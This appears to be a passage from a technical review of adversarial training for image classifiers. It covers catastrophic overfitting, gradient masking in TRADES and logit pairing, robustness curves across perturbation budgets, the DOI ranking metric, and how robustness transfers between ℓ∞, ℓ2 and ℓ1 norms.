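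N-FGSM matched or beat GradAlign in most of de Jorge and colleagues' comparisons with a third of the compute. Larger perturbations alone do not explain this, because FGSM without noise collapsed even with large step sizes. With noise of size ε, a step of 1.25ε gave 49.68% robust accuracy and a step of 1.5ε gave zero, so a bigger step needs more noise. N-FGSM avoids the collapse even though its noise makes the perturbations larger in ℓ2. This counts against Andriushchenko and Flammarion's earlier explanation that random starts help mainly by making perturbations smaller, because the loss is closer to linear over short distances. De Jorge and colleagues suggest that training with noise smooths the loss surface, which would have a similar effect to GradAlign's penalty.

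Whether training collapses depends as much on the training budget as on the method. On ImageNet, plain FGSM training gave 25.9% robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255 but only 0.08% at 6/255. At 6/255, N-FGSM gave 17.1% and random-start FGSM gave 16.5%. Training with two PGD steps also collapsed on CIFAR-10 at larger budgets, and N-FGSM needed different settings at a few of the largest budgets. De Jorge and colleagues found no competitive setting for GradAlign on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, when they used a larger network and budgets of 6/255 or more. A single-step method that was stable in one experiment may not be stable in another.

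Researchers have since tried many other remedies, including methods listed in *SORA* (2026) that adjust the step size during training or reuse perturbations from earlier training. The 2025 work on images whose loss falls under attack penalises those images directly and reports that this eliminates the collapse. That claim looks too strong given a comparison table in Pan, where a version of this method reaches 47.4% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 but averages 8.7% on Tiny-ImageNet. The standard deviation on Tiny-ImageNet is 11.7 points, so at least one run must have ended with almost no robustness.

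Pan's own remedy uses the averaged weights. Training checks ten-step PGD accuracy on validation images after every epoch, and if it falls more than 8 points below its best value, the current weights go back to their running average. The underlying single-step method collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs without this reset and in none of four runs with it. These are the AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

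| Training method | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.5% |
| Pan's method with resets | 50.5% |
| GradAlign | 48.0% |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% |
| Random-start FGSM | 43.1% |
| Plain FGSM | 37.3% |

Each run keeps the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy under PGD, which is why plain FGSM doesn't score zero. A stable single-step method can come close to multi-step training at this budget, even in a test that includes a minimum-distortion attack. But Pan acknowledges that four runs are too few to rule out a collapse. The reset also fails with plain FGSM training, where the averaged weights eventually lose their robustness too. In one collapsed run, PGD accuracy stayed high on the validation images while robustness disappeared on the test images, so the check that triggers the reset can miss a collapse.

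### Logit pairing and GAIRAT

More attack steps make masking harder but don't rule it out, particularly if the training loss rewards something other than correct labels on attacked images. Logit pairing is an early example. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, trained on PGD examples and added a penalty on the difference between the class scores z (the logits) before and after the attack:

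$$\lambda\,\big\|z(x) - z(x+\delta)\big\|_2^2.$$

Training can reduce this penalty by making the scores stable throughout the budget, or only at the points that PGD reaches. Kannan and colleagues reported that adversarial logit pairing achieved 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under PGD. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, re-tested the defence under the same threat model and found 0.6% accuracy. Vivek and Babu cite this result as a case where accuracy drops sharply as PGD takes more steps.

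The penalty does not always cause masking, however. Pan's method includes the same squared difference between scores, along with a second penalty on the scores of the whole batch. FAB and Square found no errors on its networks that the two APGD attacks had missed.

GAIRAT (geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training) gives more weight to training images that PGD can push across the decision boundary in fewer steps. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Pagnotta and colleagues (2021) multiplied the network's class scores by a positive constant before running PGD, which lowered its accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 55% to 44%.

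Scaling the scores changes the direction of PGD's steps on cross-entropy without changing any prediction. The gradient of cross-entropy is an average over the wrong classes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the correct class has a score of 1, the closest wrong class has 0.8, and eight others have 0.5. The closest class then gets only 14% of the weight, so PGD moves mostly toward classes that are further away. If the attack multiplies every score by 10, the closest class gets 72%. FAB and targeted APGD don't need this correction because the scale doesn't affect them.

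### TRADES

TRADES, by Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), is a widely used alternative to standard adversarial training. Its loss is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x),\, f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big],$$

where f_θ(x) here stands for the class probabilities, CE is cross-entropy on the unaltered image, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The weight β sets how much robustness counts relative to ordinary accuracy. The attack compares the network's outputs with each other rather than with the correct label, much as in logit pairing.

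Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found that this loss sometimes leads to masking even though the training attack takes ten steps. They trained the same network on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, at a budget of 8/255 and changed only the random seed. These are the accuracies for two of the runs:

| Attack | Stable run | Unstable run |
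|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 55.9% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 24.4% | 28.7% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 23.9% | 19.2% |
| APGD, ratio of score differences | 21.3% | 18.9% |
| FAB | 21.7% | 19.2% |
| Square | 24.3% | 12.2% |
| AutoAttack | 20.3% | 10.4% |

The unstable network scores higher than the stable one under ten-step PGD, but it is only about half as robust under AutoAttack. Li and colleagues chose each run's final checkpoint by its PGD accuracy on validation images, which can favour the checkpoints with the worst gradient masking.

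Minimum-distortion search did little to expose the problem here. FAB did no better than APGD and failed to break nearly nine images in every hundred that AutoAttack showed to be vulnerable. Square found most of the errors that FAB and APGD missed. FAB is well suited to a network that misclassifies points close to the image but classifies points further out correctly. Unlike Square, however, it follows gradients, so a rugged loss surface can trap it as easily as it traps PGD.

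To see which settings trigger the effect, Li and colleagues called a run unstable if accuracy under ten-step PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square. They trained ten networks for each of these settings on CIFAR-100:

| β | Batch size | Learning rate | Unstable runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 0.1 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | 128 | 0.1 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | 256 | 0.1 | 7 of 10 |
| 3 | 512 | 0.1 | 0 of 10 |
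| 3 | 128 | 0.01 | 0 of 10 |
| 6 | 128 | 0.1 | 1 of 10 |
| 6 | 256 | 0.1 | 0 of 10 |

A small β, small batches, a high learning rate and a larger number of classes all make masking more likely. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, one of six runs with a batch size of 256 was unstable at β = 1, and none were at β = 3 or 6. On CIFAR-100, all three runs at β = 1 were unstable even though the learning rate was lowered during training. They averaged 28.8% accuracy under PGD and 4.8% under AutoAttack. These results are a reason to distrust PGD figures for TRADES at low β, but they don't show that TRADES masks gradients in general.

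Li and colleagues detect the problem during training with the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), which measures how much further the loss could rise, by a linear estimate, from the point where PGD stopped. If PGD ends at xᵏ, then

$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x^k) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\langle x+\delta-x^k,\; \nabla L(x^k)\big\rangle = \varepsilon\,\|\nabla L(x^k)\|_1 - \big\langle x^k - x,\; \nabla L(x^k)\big\rangle.$$

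Suppose an image has two pixels, the budget is 0.1 and the gradient at the final point is (2, −1). If PGD has changed the pixels by (0.1, −0.1), the value is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, because both pixels have moved as far as they can in the direction that raises the loss. If it has changed them by (0.1, 0.1), the value is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, because the second pixel is at the wrong end of its range. A high average means PGD often stops at poor points, which is typical of a rugged loss surface.

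In the unstable runs, FOSC jumped within an epoch while PGD accuracy barely changed. In some of those epochs, the network was also more accurate on attacked training images than on unaltered ones, as in the FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network above. Some runs recovered without help, after an unusually large weight update that briefly lowered accuracy on unaltered images.

The fix imitates this recovery. If FOSC exceeds a threshold after an epoch, training adds Gaussian noise to the images in the next ten batches, which causes a large update. The fix also excludes any checkpoint whose FOSC is too high. When Li and colleagues applied it to the unstable seeds, average accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.9% to 20.0%, while accuracy under PGD fell from 27.6% to 24.5%, making both almost the same as in the stable runs.

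## What happens at budgets larger or smaller than the one used in training?

If a network is robust at its training budget ε, it is also robust at every smaller budget under the same norm, because any change that fits within the smaller budget also fits within ε. Robustness at ε does not guarantee robustness at larger budgets, so a network can fail just outside its training budget even without gradient masking.

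### What training at a fixed budget rewards

If training minimised the number of errors directly, its objective would be

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[d^*(x_i) \le \varepsilon\big].$$

An image adds nothing to this sum whether its nearest error lies at 1.01ε or 3ε. So a minimum-distortion attack that finds an error at 1.01ε doesn't show that training failed.

In practice, training minimises cross-entropy, which never quite reaches zero, so it may keep increasing the distance to the nearest error even after no errors remain within the budget. For example, suppose the linear classifier with weights (3, 4) has two classes, and its score of 1 is the log-odds of the correct one. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the worst change lowers the score by 0.7, to 0.3, so the classification is still correct but the loss is still above zero.

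| Classifier | Score | Score after the worst change | Cross-entropy there | Nearest-error distance (ℓ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| Constant b raised by 1 | 2 | 1.3 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Weights and b multiplied by 10 | 10 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

Raising b doubles the distance and more than halves the loss. Multiplying everything by 10 lowers the loss even further but doesn't move the boundary. Cross-entropy can therefore increase the distance beyond the budget, but a network can also lower the loss by becoming more confident. Raising b also has a drawback, because it moves the boundary towards images of the other class.

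*MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) analyses the general case. Fixed-budget training maximises a lower bound on the distance to an image's nearest error if that error lies beyond ε, and an upper bound if it lies within ε. In both cases, the bound can rise without the distance increasing.

If training left many images with minimum distortions just above the budget ε, the robustness curve would drop more steeply after ε. Risse and colleagues plotted ℓ∞ curves for networks trained on four datasets with a mixture of adversarial training and a penalty that enlarges margins. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where the training budget was 0.1, the slope changed at about 0.1. They consider this a possible sign of overfitting to the budget, but they mention it only for those two datasets. The penalty also makes it hard to tell how much of the effect comes from adversarial training.

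### Curves for networks trained at different budgets

In *Robustness (Python Library)*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) released three ImageNet networks with the same architecture, ResNet-50. One had ordinary training and the other two had adversarial training in ℓ∞, at budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. These are their accuracies, with 100 steps of PGD wherever the test budget is above zero:

| Test budget | Ordinary | Trained at 4/255 | Trained at 8/255 |
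|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.13% | 62.42% | 47.91% |
| 4/255 | 0.03% | 33.38% | 33.03% |
| 8/255 | 0.01% | 12.73% | 19.52% |
| 16/255 | 0.01% | 1.37% | 4.82% |

Doubling the training budget lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 14.5 points. It did not improve accuracy at a test budget of 4/255, only at larger ones. With linear interpolation between the measured points, the accuracy curves of the two adversarially trained networks cross at about 4.2/255.

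At a test budget of 4/255, the network trained at 8/255 still correctly classifies 69% of the images it gets right without an attack, compared with 53% for the network trained at 4/255. But it gets far fewer images right without an attack, so the two networks' overall accuracy at that test budget is nearly the same.

Some protection extends beyond the training budget. Of the images that the network trained at 4/255 classifies correctly under attack at 4/255, it still classifies 38% correctly at 8/255. For the network trained at 8/255, the corresponding figure is 25% when the attack budget rises from 8/255 to 16/255. An objective that only counted errors within the training budget would not have required this extra protection. It could come from the cross-entropy loss, or from some images being easier than others.

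All these figures are upper bounds. AutoAttack later lowered the 4/255 network's accuracy at its training budget from 33.4% to 27.6%. The two adversarially trained networks are only 0.35 points apart at that budget under PGD, so a stronger attack could easily change the budget at which their accuracies cross. It would be much less likely to overturn the 14.5-point difference on unaltered images, which involves no attack.

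Engstrom and colleagues also released an ImageNet network adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3. Its accuracy falls from 57.9% on unaltered images to 50.7% at a budget of 1, 43.0% at 2 and 35.1% at 3. The ordinary network drops from 76.1% to 3.0% at a budget of 0.5, where the adversarially trained one still has 54.4%. Adversarial training is therefore worth the loss of accuracy on unaltered images for any ℓ2 budget of 0.5 or more.

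SuperDeepFool found a median distortion of 0.80 on an ℓ2-trained ImageNet network, which may be this one. This network's accuracy under PGD falls to 50% at a budget of about 1.1, so a median that counts already misclassified images as zero would be well below the training budget of 3.

On smaller images, training above the intended test budget can help a little, as it did with GradAlign on CIFAR-10. In *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2022) used standard PGD to train a series of networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. As the training budget grew, the gains in robust accuracy shrank, while accuracy on unaltered images kept falling.

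### Larger margins than robustness needs

Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable once the budget is large enough for images of different classes to overlap. Risse and colleagues found that the smallest ℓ∞ distance between images with different labels was 0.88 on MNIST, 0.27 on CIFAR-10 and 0.07 on a set of German traffic signs.

They place the forced conflict between accuracy and robustness at roughly these distances, but it actually begins at half of them. The average of two images is equally far from both, and a classifier can give it only one label. On CIFAR-10 that point is about 34/255, and on the traffic signs about 9/255. (The measurements used samples of 10,000 images, so there could be closer pairs elsewhere.)

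The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is far below 34/255, so overlap between these images can't explain why training at 8/255 reduces accuracy. *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-off* (Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2022) offers another explanation. It reports that adversarial training increases the margin along certain adversarial directions more than robustness requires, and argues that this excess lowers accuracy.

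The margin here is the distance to the boundary in one particular direction. For an image x and a direction v of length 1, Liang and colleagues define it as

$$m(x, v) = \min\,|a| \quad \text{such that } x + a\,v \text{ lies on the decision boundary.}$$

For a correctly classified image, the nearest-error distance in ℓ2 is the smallest distance to the decision boundary over all directions. Suppose the boundary is 0.5 away in one direction and 0.6 in another, and these are the two smallest distances. If training increases them to 0.6 and 2.0, and no other direction is closer than 0.6, the nearest-error distance rises only from 0.5 to 0.6. The increase from 0.6 to 2.0 in the second direction adds nothing to ℓ2 robustness for this image, but it may put images of another class on the wrong side of the boundary. A minimum-distortion attack would measure only the 0.6 distance, so its result would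 not show the larger shift in the second direction.

As a remedy, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli propose helper-based adversarial training (HAT), which adds deliberately mislabelled examples to training. Ordinary adversarial examples keep the original image's label, so they can only push the decision boundary outwards, while examples with another label can hold it back. *Improving Adversarial Robustness* describes HAT as a version of TRADES with an extra regularisation term.

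Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli report that HAT notably improves accuracy without compromising robustness. If so, at least part of the usual loss of accuracy comes from the training method rather than from robustness itself. It is less certain that excess margin causes the loss. Liang and colleagues, who take up the same idea, write only that it might. They suspect that using one budget for every image is partly to blame, because a large budget moves images near the boundary far into another class. They therefore give each training image its own budget, as do Ding and colleagues.

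### Why the order of two models can change

Training at different budgets produces curves of different shapes, so a comparison at one budget can be misleading. Risse and colleagues surveyed 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three machine learning conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve gave results for only one budget per norm and dataset, and only five examined the budget extensively.

Suppose two models face the same five images and exact attacks give these nearest-error distances:

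| Image | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 1.50 |
| Median | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Mean | 0.59 | 0.80 |

Model A appears to have been trained at a budget of 0.5, since its errors all lie just outside it. At 0.5, robust accuracy is 100% for A and 60% for B. At 0.6, A falls to 20% while B stays at 60%, and at 1.0, A is at 0% and B at 40%. The curves cross at 0.55, above which B is more robust.

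A would therefore rank first on a benchmark at 0.5, and B would rank first by median distance. Both measurements are exact, so an evaluator would be wrong to conclude from B's larger median that A's robustness at 0.5 was an illusion.

Risse and colleagues found similar reversals among five small CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture. One had ordinary training and one standard adversarial training. A third, KW, had certified training. The last two used maximum margin regularisation (MMR), which penalises small margins. MMR + AT combines it with adversarial training, and MMR-UNIV applies it to the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms together. Their robust accuracies under ℓ∞ PGD were:

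| Test budget | Ordinary | Adversarial training | KW | MMR + AT | MMR-UNIV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 40% | 62% | 57% | 58% | 46% |
| 4/255 | 1% | 32% | 43% | 37% | 26% |
| 8/255 | 0% | 8% | 27% | 16% | 9% |

Adversarial training gives the best result at 1/255. At 4/255 it does worse than both KW and MMR + AT, and at 8/255 it is the worst of the four defences. All three budgets fall within the range that papers normally use for CIFAR-10, so an author could make either KW or adversarial training look best by choosing a budget within that range.

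The final swap, between 8% and 9%, is too small to rely on because PGD gives only upper bounds. KW's lead of 19 points at 8/255 is much harder to dismiss. PGD may still overstate KW's robustness somewhat, but the largest gap Tjeng and colleagues found on networks with certified training was 9.8 points.

Testing at a few more budgets would not establish, in general, which of two classifiers is more robust at the untested ones. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two non-overlapping finite sets of budgets, there are data and two classifiers such that one is more robust at every budget in the first set and the other at every budget in the second. Their construction needs only points on a line and two cut-offs that both classify the unaltered points perfectly. The robustness curves of real classifiers are unlikely to cross that often, but the proof rules out any general inference from robustness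 at one budget to robustness at another.

### Ranking defences over the whole curve

Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 published defences for CIFAR-10 and ten for ImageNet by robust accuracy under AutoAttack at ten different budgets. On CIFAR-10 in ℓ2, 17 of the 20 moved by at least five places as the budget changed. On ImageNet in ℓ∞, all ten moved by at least two.

The ImageNet result is cleaner evidence than the CIFAR-10 ℓ2 ranking because all ten ImageNet networks were adversarially trained in ℓ∞. Only five of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks were trained with any ℓ2 perturbations, so the ℓ2 ranking mixes the effect of the budget with the effect of changing the norm. Changes in rank can also exaggerate small differences. Each test used 1,000 images, and the scores of two of the best ImageNet networks differ by a single image at the standard budget of 4/255.

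To avoid choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues propose the Defense Optimality Index (DOI). They first run their 12,000-query combination of minimum-distortion attacks on every defence. For each image they keep the largest distance that any defence achieved:

$$d_{\text{def}}(x) = \max_{f} \, d_f(x),$$

where d_f(x) is the smallest distance at which the attacks fooled defence f. The curve for these distances is the defence frontier, the result of an imaginary model that matches the best defence on every image. The index compares areas under the curves:

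$$\mathrm{DOI}(f) = \frac{\text{area under the curve of } f}{\text{area under the defence frontier}}.$$

A defence that matched the frontier everywhere would score 100%.

The area under a robustness curve is the mean distance, so the DOI is a defence's mean distance divided by the frontier's. Because the frontier is the same for every defence in the pool, ranking by DOI is the same as ranking by mean distance. Adding a strong new defence can lower the other defences' scores without changing their order.

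For models A and B above, the frontier distances are 0.55, 0.55, 0.90, 1.20 and 1.50, with a mean of 0.94. Model A scores 0.59/0.94, or 63%, on the index, and model B scores 0.80/0.94, or 85%. B scores much higher even though it fails on two of the five images at a budget of 0.5 and A fails on none. B's extra distance on images 4 and 5 more than offsets its failures on images 1 and 2 in the mean, but it doesn't help someone who needs protection only up to 0.5.

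The six best ImageNet networks at the standard ℓ∞ budget show the same kind of disagreement. The names are those of the first authors, and both columns use the 12,000-query combination:

| Network | Robust accuracy at 4/255 | DOI |
|---|---|---|
| Rodriguez-Munoz | 54.1% | 75.0% |
| Singh (first) | 54.0% | 83.9% |
| Singh (second) | 53.1% | 82.0% |
| Singh (third) | 51.3% | 79.5% |
| Debenedetti | 46.1% | 65.9% |
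| Chen | 45.3% | 74.1% |

The Rodriguez-Munoz network has the highest robust accuracy at 4/255 but only the fourth-highest DOI. Its lead over the first Singh network is one image in 1,000, so the order of those two at 4/255 means little. The Chen network is nearly nine points behind the Rodriguez-Munoz network at 4/255, but their DOIs are less than a point apart because their curves cross at a larger budget, after which the Chen network leads.

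The difference can be larger in ℓ2. On CIFAR-10, a network by Maini and colleagues, trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations together, has a DOI of 60.4%, and a network by Wang and colleagues, trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, has a DOI of 59.5%. At the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5, however, the Wang network has a robust accuracy of 70.3% and the Maini network only 58.9%. Choosing the network with the higher DOI would therefore reduce robust accuracy at that budget by more than 11 points.

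Scionis and colleagues acknowledge the problem and advise anyone choosing between two defences to consider at which budgets they need robustness. The DOI is most useful when the size of the attacker's changes is unknown, but even then it depends on a choice about how to weight budgets. It weights all budgets equally up to the point where the frontier reaches zero, including budgets much larger than any used in training.

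One alternative is to measure the area only up to the largest budget that matters. With a limit of 0.5, model A has an area of 0.50 and model B has an area of 0.38, so A is ahead again. Setting the limit still means choosing a budget, but the score also covers robustness at smaller budgets.

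## Does the robustness hold when distance is measured in another norm?

Most adversarial training for images uses an ℓ∞ budget, while DeepFool, DDN and the Carlini-Wagner attack usually minimise ℓ2. When one of these attacks breaks an ℓ∞-trained network, the cause may be the change of norm rather than the type of attack. How much robustness carries over depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ training more than triples the ℓ2 distance to the nearest known misclassified input. On MNIST it adds very little, though gradient masking at first hid how small the gain was.

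### What one norm guarantees in another

For a change δ to an image with n values,

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \|\delta\|_1, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{n}\,\|\delta\|_\infty, \qquad \|\delta\|_1 \le \sqrt{n}\,\|\delta\|_2.$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so n is 3,072 and √n is about 55.4. If a network is truly robust at the budget in the left column, it is also robust in the other norms up to these budgets:

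| Robust at | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ 8/255 | 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| ℓ2 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ℓ1 12 | 1.0/255 | 0.22 | 12 |

The first row is weak because an ℓ2 attack can use its whole budget on one colour value. A change of 0.032 to a single value has an ℓ2 length of 0.032 and already exceeds the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. But the ℓ∞ budget also allows changes that are much longer in ℓ2. Moving every value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. There is no guarantee in ℓ0, since changing one value can mean changing it from 0 to 1.

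A network's nearest ℓ2 error can be anywhere from 0.031 to 1.74 away, depending on how many input values affect its decisions. For a linear classifier whose nearest ℓ∞ error is at distance 8/255, the nearest ℓ2 error is at 1.74 if the weights are equal on all 3,072 values and at 0.031 if all the weight is on one value.

### The MNIST network under other norms

Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 and attacked it with 100 steps of ℓ2 PGD. The attack could not find adversarial examples even at large budgets such as 4.5, which is about the ℓ2 size of a change that turns 20 pixels from black to white. In a revised version of the paper, they warn that changes this large could alter the digit itself, so the network is unlikely to be that robust. They also ran the decision-based Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted class. It starts from an image that the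 network already misclassifies and moves towards the original while keeping the error. Under this attack, the network was much more vulnerable in ℓ2 than the PGD results suggested, though still more robust than an ordinary network.

The elastic-net attack comes from *EAD* (2017). It adds an ℓ1 penalty to the Carlini-Wagner objective,

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|\delta\|_1 + c\,\max\big(g(x+\delta),\,0\big),$$

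which favours large changes to a few pixels. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples*, used it on the MNIST network. The network's creators had held a public competition that limited attacks to an ℓ∞ size of 0.3, and Sharma and Chen relaxed that limit. Their examples transferred from other networks and had little visible distortion, but their average ℓ∞ size was high. They therefore don't contradict the claim of robustness at 0.3. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, describe the attack as causing less ℓ∞ distortion than earlier ones, which doesn't fit Sharma and Chen's own account.

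Galloway and colleagues also list cruder changes that defeat the network, including flipping five random pixels. Flipping five pixels is a change with an ℓ2 norm of only 2.2 but an ℓ∞ norm of 1.

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, attacked MNIST networks in several norms, with and without gradients, and designed a decision-based attack that minimises the number of changed pixels. Mądry and colleagues cite this work as evidence that PGD had overestimated their network's ℓ2 robustness. Schott and colleagues also proposed a classifier that models what the images of each class look like. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) write in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that versions of this classifier are highly robust in ℓ∞ or in ℓ2, but none is highly robust in both.

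Tramèr and Boneh then trained MNIST networks on adversarial examples from one norm or from three. The "avg" strategy trains on the examples from every norm, and the "max" strategy trains only on the one with the highest loss. They attacked 1,000 test digits with gradient-based attacks in every norm and with decision-based attacks. An image counts as correct in the last column only if the network withstands every attack in all three norms.

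| Training | No attack | ℓ∞ 0.3 | ℓ1 10 | ℓ2 2 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.4% | 0.0% | 12.4% | 8.5% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 99.1% | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| ℓ1 | 98.9% | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| ℓ2 | 98.5% | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| Avg | 97.3% | 76.7% | 53.9% | 58.3% | 49.9% |
| Max | 97.2% | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |

The ℓ∞-trained network is hardly more robust than the ordinary one in ℓ1 and ℓ2. The best multi-norm network reaches 52.4% accuracy on all three norms together. If one network could match each network trained for a single norm in that norm, and its errors fell on the same images in all three, it would reach 71.8%.

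### How threshold filters block the gradient

Mądry and colleagues looked inside their MNIST network and found that its first layer used only three of its 32 filters. Each of the three had a single non-zero weight, so it only rescaled the image. With the bias and the ReLU that follow, such a filter computes

$$z = \max\big(0,\; \alpha\,(x - \tau)\big),$$

where x is a pixel value and τ a threshold. Suppose τ is 0.3 and α is 1. An ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.3 can raise a black pixel from 0 to 0.3 at most, which leaves z at 0. Most MNIST pixels are black, so the filter removes most of the attack. This is real robustness, and PGD isn't misled, because no change within the budget to those pixels would have any effect.

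An ℓ2 attack with a budget of 2 can turn four black pixels white, which raises z from 0 to 0.7 at each. But z stays at 0 until the pixel passes 0.3, so the gradient at a black pixel is zero and gives PGD no direction in which to change it. Tramèr and Boneh found that the loss in these norms looks like a step function. An attack that doesn't use gradients can get past the flat part by changing a pixel in one large step.

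Thresholds may also explain why the network's accuracy drops abruptly in ℓ∞ just past its budget. Croce and Hein measured its accuracy under PGD as 87.6% at 0.3, 64.7% at 0.325 and 13.8% at 0.35. Mądry and colleagues suggest that training tuned the thresholds to the exact budget.

The gradient masking was a side effect of ℓ∞ training, but it can also lower the loss when training on other norms. Tramèr and Boneh report that the ℓ∞-trained network had a lower loss under gradient-based ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks than the networks trained on those attacks. Networks trained only on ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacks happened to reach a solution with higher loss that seems to be genuinely robust. The multi-norm networks learned thresholds to resist the ℓ∞ attack, and these masked the gradient for the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. Single-step training is known to reach the same degenerate minimum, but these networks reached it while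 training on strong multi-step attacks.

### Separating real weakness from masking

Masking can inflate a measured robust accuracy but can't lower it. To separate it from real weakness, an evaluator has to compare several attacks in the new norm at the same budget. Croce and Hein's results for two ℓ∞-trained networks allow such a comparison. PGD and FAB both have 100 restarts, and the middle column is the Carlini-Wagner attack for ℓ2 and the elastic-net attack for ℓ1:

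| Network and test budget | PGD | Carlini-Wagner or elastic-net | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 87.6% | – | 88.5% |
| MNIST, ℓ2 1.5 | 77.0% | 77.6% | 12.2% |
| MNIST, ℓ2 2 | 57.8% | 64.4% | 0.2% |
| MNIST, ℓ1 5 | 88.2% | 76.0% | 17.6% |
| MNIST, ℓ1 10 | 70.3% | 27.4% | 2.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 48.0% | 48.4% | 48.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 1 | 33.8% | 22.8% | 21.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 12.5 | 33.9% | 7.1% | 8.7% |

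On MNIST, the robust accuracies measured by PGD and FAB are within one percentage point of each other in ℓ∞, the training norm, but differ by more than 50 points in ℓ2 and ℓ1. PGD's figures are high in those two norms because gradient masking hides a real weakness that FAB exposes. At an ℓ2 budget of 2, the ℓ∞-trained network and an ordinary one both score 0.2%. At an ℓ1 budget of 10, the ℓ∞-trained network does worse than the ordinary one, with 2.4% against 8.4%.

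Minimizing distortion doesn't by itself explain FAB's success, since the Carlini-Wagner attack also minimizes distortion and did no better than PGD. Croce and Hein credit FAB's use of the gradient's direction regardless of its size, but this can't be the whole explanation because a gradient entry of exactly zero has no direction. Restarts also had a large effect, reducing accuracy under FAB at an ℓ2 budget of 1.5 from 47.0% with one start to 12.2% with 100.

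The CIFAR-10 network shows no such masking at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Three quite different attacks agree to within half a point, so the fall in accuracy from 79.4% on unaltered images to about 48% is real. The gain from adversarial training is also real, since an ordinary network scores only 8.0% even at the smaller budget of 0.4. PGD is weaker than other attacks at larger budgets, but probably not because of the change of norm. It is also weaker on this network in ℓ∞, where it leaves accuracy at 22.4% against FAB's 14.4% at 10/255, and on the ordinary network in ℓ1.

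FAB's mean distances, which leave out images that the network already gets wrong, show how much each kind of training gained in each norm:

| Dataset and training | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.066 | 1.00 | 6.04 |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 0.326 | 1.12 | 3.36 |
| MNIST, ℓ2 | 0.170 | 2.24 | 12.16 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.006 | 0.21 | 2.87 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 0.024 | 0.73 | 6.03 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0.019 | 0.70 | 8.05 |

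On MNIST, ℓ∞ training multiplied the ℓ∞ distance by five, barely changed the ℓ2 distance and nearly halved the ℓ1 distance. An evaluator who relied on the elastic-net attack would have concluded that the ℓ1 distance increased, because the distance that attack found rose from 6.38 to 8.26. On CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ training increased all three distances, and the ℓ∞-trained network's ℓ2 distance is as large as that of the ℓ2-trained network.

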